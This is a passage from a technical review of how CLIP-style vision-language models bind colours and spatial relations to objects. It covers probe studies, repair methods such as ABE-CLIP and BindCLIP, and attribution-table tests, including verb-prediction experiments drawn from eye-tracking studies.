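Direct tests show that binding fails in ordinary CLIP. In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) used CLIP to score pictures of two objects against the true caption and a swapped one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and CLIP scored the true caption higher in 56% of cases on CLEVR and in 51% and 50% on two sets of rendered animals.

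CLIP's vectors appear to do more than list the colours and objects, because a linear classifier can predict each object's colour from the image vector or the text vector alone. The team trained a separate classifier, or probe, for each kind of object, such as one for the colour of cubes. No combination of object and attribute appeared in both the training and the test data. On the three datasets, the probes were right in 95% to 99% of cases for images and 99% to 100% for text.

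Random guessing among CLEVR's eight colours gives 12% accuracy, but this is too low a baseline because a probe could guess right half the time from a vector that listed a scene's two colours without assigning them to objects. Koishigarina's team trained encoders to recognise attributes without assigning them, and probes on these encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text. Probes on CLIP's vectors reached 96% and 100% on the same kind of test, which is 30 points higher for images and 15 points higher for text.

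A second experiment supports the result for images. The team made scenes full of green spheres and red cubes and added one red sphere to half of them. Only the combination of colour and shape distinguishes the extra object. A linear classifier on the image vector detected it with more than 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects, while CLIP's caption scores stayed at chance.

Adding two coordinates to the toy model shows how both findings can be true. The fifth coordinate of the caption vector is 0.2 for the true caption and −0.2 for the swapped one, and the image vector is always zero there. The sixth coordinate of the image vector is 0.3 for the original picture and −0.3 for one with the colours exchanged, and the caption vector is always zero there. A probe can recover the binding perfectly from either vector. But the dot product multiplies each of these values by zero, so both captions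 still score 0.24.

#### Reconnecting the two vectors

A matrix that copies the text's fifth coordinate into the sixth would fix the toy model. The true caption would gain 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and score 0.30, and the swapped caption would drop to 0.18. Koishigarina and colleagues tried this on CLIP. They left both encoders unchanged and trained one matrix M to transform the text vector, using swapped captions as wrong answers:

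s = g(a) · M h(b)

Accuracy on the swap test rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR's test images, and from 53% to 97% and 50% to 94% on the animals. The cosine similarity between the weights of the text and image probes also rose, from 0.20 to 0.75 on CLEVR.

The gains were much smaller on photographs. On the attribute part of ARO, a benchmark of photographs with swapped captions, accuracy rose from 63% to 69%. On SugarCrepe's swapped captions, which a language model wrote to sound natural, it rose from 62% to 74%. CLIP's vectors may hold less information about binding in natural scenes, or they may hold it in a form that one matrix cannot use.

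The matrix M would be easy to combine with integrated Jacobians, without computing new derivatives. It acts after the text encoder, so each token vector tⱼ becomes Mtⱼ, and a table entry becomes cᵢ · Mtⱼ. Comparing the tables with and without M would show where the toy model's extra 0.06 comes from in a real model.

### Does a single vector rule out binding?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that no amount of training could solve the problem. They set out to prove that unit vectors compared by cosine similarity cannot represent both a picture's content and its attribute bindings.

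A picture of a car and a ball should be more similar to "car" and "ball" than to the names of objects it doesn't show. Kang's team therefore look for the image vector that maximises similarity to the two objects minus similarity to all others. If the vectors for all objects sum to roughly zero, the best choice is the sum of the car's vector and the ball's vector, scaled to length 1.

Next, they assume that making an object red changes its vector by adding a multiple p of the text vector for "red". If "red" is equally similar to cars and balls, p is the same for both. A red car and a black ball then have the vector

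(1 − δ)(car + ball) + p · red + q · black

up to scaling, where δ is small and q is the multiple for black. A black car and a red ball have exactly the same vector, so no caption can tell the pictures apart.

The first step requires more than the team's own condition, which is only that the names of objects in the picture score higher than the names of absent ones. Many vectors satisfy this condition besides the one that maximises the difference. In the extended toy model, the vectors for the original and recoloured pictures have the same length and are equally similar to "cube", and both are more similar to "cube" than to the name of an absent shape. The two vectors still differ in the sixth coordinate. A vector can therefore encode both content and binding if it has enough coordinates.

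The second step depends on "red" shifting every object's vector in the same direction. Kang and colleagues call this a strong assumption and test it in a simulation by adding random noise to the vectors. The cosine similarity between the two bindings stayed close to 1. But random noise is an unlikely alternative to the assumption, since a trained encoder could shift cars and balls in systematically different directions. Even a cosine of nearly 1 can leave a difference large enough to rank two captions.

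Measurements on CLIP also contradict the conclusion. If the two bindings had the same image vector, Koishigarina's probes could not have reached 95%. Kang's team write that re-projecting CLIP's vectors wouldn't help, but the trained matrix re-projects them and does help. The team's own attempts with fine-tuning and a learned scorer failed, but those were tested on spatial relations, where the outcome may well be different. The argument shows only that an encoder cannot bind attributes to objects if it adds up its objects and changes each of them in the same way for "red".

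### Scoring words and patches separately

If the sum over tokens loses the binding, a score that keeps the tokens apart might recover it. In the toy model, averaging the highest value for each of the four words gives 0.06 for the true caption and 0.045 for the swapped one, although the two tables have the same sum.

*ABE-CLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea without training. The method takes the similarities between final token and patch vectors, as in ITSM, averages the five highest for each token, and averages the results over the tokens. This average makes up 70% of the new score, and CLIP's ordinary score makes up the other 30%.

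These similarities alone often connect an adjective to the wrong object. For "a yellow cylinder and a red cube", the vector for "red" matched patches on the cylinder. Zhang's team therefore adjust the token vectors first. They add the average effect of "red" on similar nouns to the vector for "cube" and subtract the average effect of "yellow". They also add the vector for "cube" to the vector for "red". After these changes, "red" matches the cube. This isn't evidence that CLIP had bound the colour to the cube, because a parser supplied the pairing and the new vector for "red" includes the vector for "cube".

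The method's accuracy in choosing the true caption over a swapped one is as follows. ABC-6K consists of COCO captions with at least two colours:

| Model (ViT-B/16) | ARO attributes | SugarCrepe swaps | ABC-6K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.9% | 64.9% | 63.2% |
| CLIP with ABE | 67.1% | 64.9% | 66.3% |
| FG-CLIP | 64.7% | 71.0% | 72.3% |
| FG-CLIP with ABE | 84.5% | 82.0% | 85.5% |

FG-CLIP's training matched phrases with image regions and included subtly wrong captions. ABE helps FG-CLIP far more than it helps ordinary CLIP, whose training never uses the final patch vectors. The gains may be slightly overstated, since the team chose the 70/30 split based on its results on these same benchmarks.

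Kang and colleagues also use a map of token–patch similarities, but train a small convolutional network to turn it into a score. The network can learn to use the reversed pattern in ordinary CLIP's maps. On ViT-B/16, it raised accuracy on ARO's attributes from 61.8% to 68.1%. On a CLEVR test with four possible answers, it scored 39.9%, compared with 20.2% for CLIP, which was below chance.

The trained matrix, ABE and the convolutional network try to repair binding in very different ways, but with ordinary CLIP all three score between 67% and 69% on ARO's attributes. This may be about as much binding as such methods can recover from the original encoders on photographs. Neither kind of token–patch map is an integrated-Jacobian table, so it is unknown how well those tables would do with the same scoring.

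### A test for attribution tables

A test of second-order attributions on attributes should isolate binding from everything else that affects the score. Integrated Jacobians allow this through the choice of references. Instead of a black image and padding, use the same scene with the two colours exchanged and the caption with the two colour words exchanged. The table then sums to

s(picture, caption) − s(recoloured picture, caption) − s(picture, swapped caption) + s(recoloured picture, swapped caption)

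The same colours, shapes and words occur on both sides of each comparison, so a model that only adds them up gets zero. The toy model gets 0.24 − 0.24 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0. With the matrix, it gets 0.30 − 0.18 − 0.18 + 0.30 = 0.24.

CLEVR would suit this test because its generator can recolour objects exactly. Ordinary CLIP is near chance on swapped captions, so its total should be close to zero on average, while the same encoders with the trained matrix should have a clearly positive average. These totals follow from the scores, so they only check the calculation. The attributions themselves pass if the positive entries lie on the two objects and if covering those patches in both pictures reduces the total more than covering the same number of other patches.

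Word order needs a separate control that replaces the swapped caption with "a red cube and a yellow cylinder", which means the same as the original. If the table's total is still large, it reflects word order rather than which object is red.

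## Relation words and verbs

In "the cube left of the sphere", the words "left of" describe a relation between two regions. Each entry in an attribution table pairs one token with one patch, so no single entry can link "left of" to both regions. Adding entries for one token and two patches would make the table far larger. A ViT-B/16 image has 19,110 pairs of patches, so a 30-token caption would need 573,300 of these entries. FIxLIP, the masking method from Baniecki and colleagues, scores pairs of patches but is also limited to two features at a time. It would have to spread the relation over three pairs: the cube and the sphere, "left of" and the cube, and "left of" and the sphere.

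A relation can still affect a table of pairs, because each encoder mixes information between positions. Moeller and colleagues attribute to hidden layers, where the vector at the cube's position may already hold information about the sphere beside it, and the vector at the word "sphere" may hold information about the words "the cube left of".

### Swapping the nouns

In a toy model, the shared space has three coordinates, for cube, sphere and layout. The layout coordinate is positive when the cube is on the left and negative when it is on the right. The references are zero, and the model does not divide vectors by their length. In a picture with the cube on the left, the cube's region contributes (0.3, 0, 0.15) to the image vector and the sphere's region contributes (0, 0.3, 0.15). The layout depends on both objects, so the two regions contribute equally to its coordinate.

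On the text side, the left-to-right mask means that only the last noun's position can hold the whole relation. In the true caption, "cube" contributes (0.2, 0, 0), "left of" contributes nothing, and "sphere" contributes (0, 0.2, 0.2). In "the sphere left of the cube", "sphere" contributes (0, 0.2, 0) and "cube" contributes (0.2, 0, −0.2). The attributions are:

| Token | True caption, cube region | True caption, sphere region | Swapped caption, cube region | Swapped caption, sphere region |
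|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cube" | 0.06 | 0 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| "left of" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "sphere" | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Total | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The true caption scores 0.18 and the swapped one 0.06, so this model gets the relation right, but that is hard to tell from the attributions. The values for "left of" are zero in both captions, and in the true caption "sphere" has a positive value on the cube, which looks like a confusion between the two objects.

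It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and infer from a plausible attribution that the score depends on which object the caption places on the left. If we replace the layout coordinate with one for "something in the left half of the picture", to which the cube's region contributes 0.3 and the words "left of" contribute 0.2, then "left of" has a value of 0.06 on the cube and 0 on the sphere, as one would hope. But the caption scores 0.18 whether or not the nouns are swapped.

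Comparing the two scores therefore shows whether a model distinguishes the captions, without the need for a table. The table can also show where the difference arises, but this needs careful interpretation when the whole relation appears at the last noun.

The table is more useful with the mirrored picture and the swapped caption as references, as in the colour test. The total is then 0.18 − 0.06 − 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.24 for the first model and zero for the second. A model could also pass by always matching the first noun to the left-hand object. To rule this out, one can repeat the test with "the sphere right of the cube", which describes the same picture with the nouns in reverse order.

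### How left and right can enter a vector

Kang and colleagues extend their impossibility argument from attributes to relations. They argue that CLIP's space can't accurately represent both where objects are ("to the left") and how they are arranged ("left of"). The proof again starts from their formula for the combined vector of two objects, which is a weakness because a trained encoder need not follow that formula.

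A small experiment by Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, shows that contrastive training can at least teach "left of". Each image is a row of ten pixels, with each object filling one pixel, and the captions have the form "X is on the left of Y". After training on enough kinds of object, the models could also choose the right caption for pairs of objects they had only seen singly. Adding more kinds of object helped much more than adding more layouts.

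To learn how the image encoder does this, the team reduced it to a single attention layer. One part of that layer made the class token attend mostly to the right-hand object, whichever object it was, while the other parts made it attend more to the left. The preference came from an interaction between object and position vectors that made attention rise steadily from one end of the row to the other. When the team removed this interaction, the model's accuracy at telling left from right fell to nearly 50%.

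Attention weights must sum to 1, so moving one object changes how much weight the class token gives the other. An object's contribution to the image vector can therefore depend on where its neighbour is. A table of word-region pairs could then partly reflect the relation between two objects, even if no single entry covers both.

The training data contained both orders of every pair, so the objects' names alone couldn't identify the correct caption. Web captions seldom require a model to distinguish the two orders. According to *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), the contrastive loss allows a model to ignore parts of a caption when an image's most noticeable features are enough to identify it in the batch. The paper also reports that models perform worse with "left" and "right" than with "on" and "under".

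### What reaches the caption vector

The relation word itself gets into CLIP's text encoder without trouble, but little of it reaches the end token. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, generated captions from lists of the objects and relations in photographs. They then changed one relation, such as "on" to "beneath", or one colour. A linear classifier learned to identify the relation or colour from CLIP's vectors for the original captions, and the team tested it on the edited ones. Its score is its accuracy minus the accuracy of guessing, so the highest possible score is about 0.92 for colours and 0.94 for relations. The results for ViT-B/32 were:

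| Input to the classifier | Colour | Spatial relation |
|---|---|---|
| Final vectors at the edited word | 0.917 | 0.930 |
| Final vector at the end token | 0.312 | 0.070 |
| Counts of the words in the caption | 0.332 | 0.372 |

At the end token, the classifier got 94% of the word-count score for colours but only 19% for relations. Part of the loss came from long captions, most of which had five sentences. When the caption contained only the edited sentence, the figures rose to 98% for colours and 52% for relations.

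This limits what an attribution table can show about a relation word. A patch's total over all tokens depends on the text only through the caption vector. If replacing "on" with "beneath" hardly changes that vector, it hardly changes any patch's total, however large the two words' values are. In Garg and Shani's test, the end token's states before and after changing the relation had an average cosine similarity of 0.992, compared with 0.943 for changing the colour. This fits Zhao and colleagues' earlier finding that adding a location word left the heatmap almost unchanged.

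Garg and Shani also swapped the two nouns in 1,280 single-sentence captions and trained a classifier to tell the original captions from the swapped ones. It was right 57.4% of the time, which they interpret as a weak trace of which object is where. I don't think the test can establish this, because nothing about word order marks "cat on mat" as the original and "mat on cat" as the swap. The classifier has to rely on which nouns usually come first, so it could do badly even with vectors that recorded the order perfectly. Training the classifier to identify the object on top would be a fairer test, and probes of that sort recovered the colours of objects from CLIP's text vectors almost perfectly.

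### Verbs and the objects that suit them

Verbs can be easier to capture in a table of pairs than "left of", because a verb may match a single region. Hands can match "holding", and a cake can match "eat" even if nobody is eating it. CLIP is still weaker on verbs than on nouns. On SVO-Probes, a benchmark of sentences with a subject, a verb and an object, *DisCoCLIP* (2025) reports CLIP's accuracy as 77.6% on verbs, 82.8% on subjects and 90.1% on objects. *VerbDiff* (2025) compared sentences about a person and a bicycle and found that CLIP gave high similarities to all the verbs, even ones that people consider quite different.

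Shankar and colleagues used integrated Jacobians to test whether a verb directs attribution to a suitable object before the caption names it. They took their pictures and sentences from an experiment with human participants in *Incremental interpretation at verbs* (Altmann and Kamide, 1999).

In one picture from that experiment, a boy sits among toys and a birthday cake. Participants heard either "The boy will eat the cake" or "The boy will move the cake" while a camera tracked their eyes. The cake is the only edible object, so "eat" singles it out, whereas "move" also fits the toys. Participants first looked at the cake before hearing the word "cake" in 54% of trials after "eat" and 38% after "move". In a repeat that didn't ask participants to judge whether the sentence fitted the picture, the figures were 32% and 18%.

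The comparison verb isn't completely neutral. Altmann and Kamide asked 50 people to complete sentences such as "the boy will move the", and the participants chose the target object about twice as often as any other object.

#### From a table to a gaze preference

Shankar's team used 18 pictures, although the 1999 article describes 16. For each picture and sentence, they computed one attribution table for the complete sentence and processed it as follows:

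1. Add up the columns from the beginning of the sentence to each word. The heatmap for "the boy will eat" is the sum of the columns for those four words.
2. Set negative values to zero and scale the rest to sum to 1. (Whether negative values carry information is disputed, as the results for objects showed.)
3. Add up the values in a box around each object, with a margin of one patch on every side.
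4. Subtract the average of the other objects from the value of the target. This is the target preference.

If the cake has 0.45 and the three toys have 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the target preference is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35.

Shankar and colleagues rely on the left-to-right mask to keep "cake" from affecting the vector at "eat", but "cake" can still affect the attribution to "eat". That attribution measures how far "eat" moves the caption vector through the end token, which attends to every word. "Cake" can change how much weight the end token gives to "eat", so the heatmap for "the boy will eat" may partly depend on a word a listener wouldn't have heard yet. Both sentences end in "the cake", so comparing the verbs should cancel some of this influence. Computing the table for the shortened text "the boy will eat" would remove it entirely.

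#### Results for four models

The table shows how much higher the target preference was with a verb like "eat" than with one like "move". "Before the noun" covers the verb and the following "the". The interaction is how much this difference changes from one part of the sentence to the other.

| Model | Before the noun | At the noun | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 0.262 (p = 0.011) | −0.007 (p = 0.946) | −0.269 (p = 0.062) |
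| DataComp ViT-B/16 | 0.227 (p = 0.007) | 0.055 (p = 0.497) | −0.171 (p = 0.141) |
| DataComp ViT-L/14 | 0.263 (p = 0.010) | 0.115 (p = 0.245) | −0.147 (p = 0.292) |
| DFN ViT-L/14 | 0.318 (p = 0.002) | −0.034 (p = 0.732) | −0.352 (p = 0.014) |
| All four together | 0.267 (p < 0.001) | 0.033 (p = 0.576) | −0.235 (p = 0.005) |

In all four models, attribution moved to the cake before the caption named it, and the choice of verb made little difference after the caption named it. Altmann and Kamide found the same general pattern in people, and Shankar's team found it in the models without any fine-tuning.

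The results for each model are more reliable than the combined results. The combined analysis lets the average target preference differ between pictures but assumes that the verb has the same effect in every picture. All four models processed the same 18 pictures, so they don't provide four independent tests. If "eat" has an especially strong effect in the cake picture, it probably does so in every model. The evidence is stronger for the effect before the noun, which is significant in each model, than for the decline at the noun, which is significant in only one.

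There were also some misses. For "The woman will bathe", the best model highlighted the woman instead of the baby, which is reasonable because "bathe" without an object usually means she bathes herself.

#### The excluded model

The table omits the ViT-B/16 trained on DFN data, which gave the target negative values. Shankar's team argue that this makes the target preference impossible to interpret. But their own processing turns negative values into zeros. With the target at zero, the preference could still be calculated, though it could not be positive.

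The exception may be due to a processing error or a real weakness of the model. In Moeller's COCO tests, the untuned ViT-B/16 trained on DFN data was much worse than OpenAI's model at locating objects. Until someone finds the cause, it is best to say that the result holds for four of the five models tested.

### Prediction or association?

CLIP may highlight the cake only because captions with "eat" often accompany photographs of food. Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish this learned association from a prediction based on the whole sentence. They add that the human experiment can't either, and that such associations may be the basis of human prediction.

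Their text-only baseline, meant to show what the picture contributes, compares CLIP's text vector for the sentence so far with its vector for each object's name. The verb effect was 0.007 and not significant (p = 0.081). Shankar's team suggest that the effect becomes clear only when CLIP links the text to the scene. This argument is weak with only 18 pictures, because the baseline's effect is in the same direction and its test statistic of 1.78 isn't far below the lowest value for the CLIP models, 2.63. A baseline based on visual prominence can't show any verb effect, because it ignores the sentence.

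A better design would keep the verb and change the subject. Kamide, Altmann and Haywood (2003) did this with 64 people in *The time-course of prediction in incremental sentence processing*. One picture showed a man, a girl, a motorbike, a carousel, beer and sweets. "The man will ride" and "The girl will ride" use the same verb, but the man is more likely to ride the motorbike and the girl the carousel. "The man will taste" and "The girl will taste" test whether people simply associate the man with motorbikes.

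During the verb, participants began to look at the motorbike in 9% of trials with "The man will ride" and in 6% with each of the other three beginnings. (Each figure also includes the equivalent looks at the other objects.) The effect is small, but it depended on the combination of subject and verb rather than on either alone.

The same sentences would work for CLIP, with one change to the processing. Suppose "man" adds 0.02 to the motorbike and "ride" adds 0.04, while the rest of the picture always has 0.04. After scaling, the motorbike has 60% of the attribution for "The man will ride", 50% for "The girl will ride", 33% for "The man will taste" and 0% for "The girl will taste". Replacing the girl with the man adds 10 points after "ride" but 33 after "taste". The scaling alone creates this apparent combined effect of subject and verb, since the two associations only add up in the unscaled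 values.

Using unscaled values from the column for "ride" avoids this problem. With the same picture and text that stops at "ride", one would subtract the carousel's value from the motorbike's, first with "the man" as the subject and then with "the girl". A fixed association between "ride" and things that people ride should give about the same difference both times. If the difference is larger for the man, the text encoder has combined the verb with its subject.

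Shankar's team also propose showing two edible objects, one more strongly associated with "eat". If CLIP favours that object even though both suit the sentence equally well, association is the more likely explanation.

### BindCLIP

A table of pairs doesn't contain relations, but another program can infer them from the table. If the values for "cube" lie to the left of the values for "sphere", the program can detect this by comparing the two locations. *BindCLIP* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a scoring method that works roughly like this.

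BindCLIP leaves CLIP's encoders unchanged and compares two captions for the same image. It distributes each token's weight over the image patches according to how well they match. Each patch can receive only a limited amount of weight, so a patch assigned to "cube" is less available to "sphere". The method then locates the words that differ between the captions, both in the image and relative to the words the captions share. It adds the result to the difference between CLIP's ordinary scores.

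To test how much the pairing matters, Song's team replaced the distribution with the product of its token and patch totals. Each token and patch kept its total weight, but words were no longer paired with particular regions. The same operation turned all three dog-and-ball tables into the undifferentiated one. Accuracy on the development tests fell by 9.49 points. It fell by between 4.7 and 14.3 points on each of the four spatial tests, and by at most 2.6 on the tests of objects, attributes, roles and negation.

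The large spatial losses follow almost directly from the design, because giving every word the same distribution over the patches puts "cube" and "sphere" in the same location. The experiment is good evidence that BindCLIP uses the pairing to distinguish arrangements, but it isn't evidence that CLIP does.

BindCLIP improves modestly on CLIP. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 57.2% on relations in ARO, and from 66.9% to 71.4% on replaced relations in SugarCrepe. What'sUp, a benchmark of simple spatial arrangements, includes pairs of pictures with the same objects in different positions. CLIP got both pictures right for 4 of 410 pairs, and BindCLIP for 17. Each picture has four captions to choose from, so random guessing would get about 26 pairs right. This suggests that even BindCLIP tends to give both pictures the same answer.

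BindCLIP's distribution of words over patches also doesn't explain CLIP's score, because CLIP never computes that distribution and the entries don't add up to the score. Integrated Jacobians can't explain BindCLIP's score in the usual way, because BindCLIP combines tokens and patches before it produces a score.
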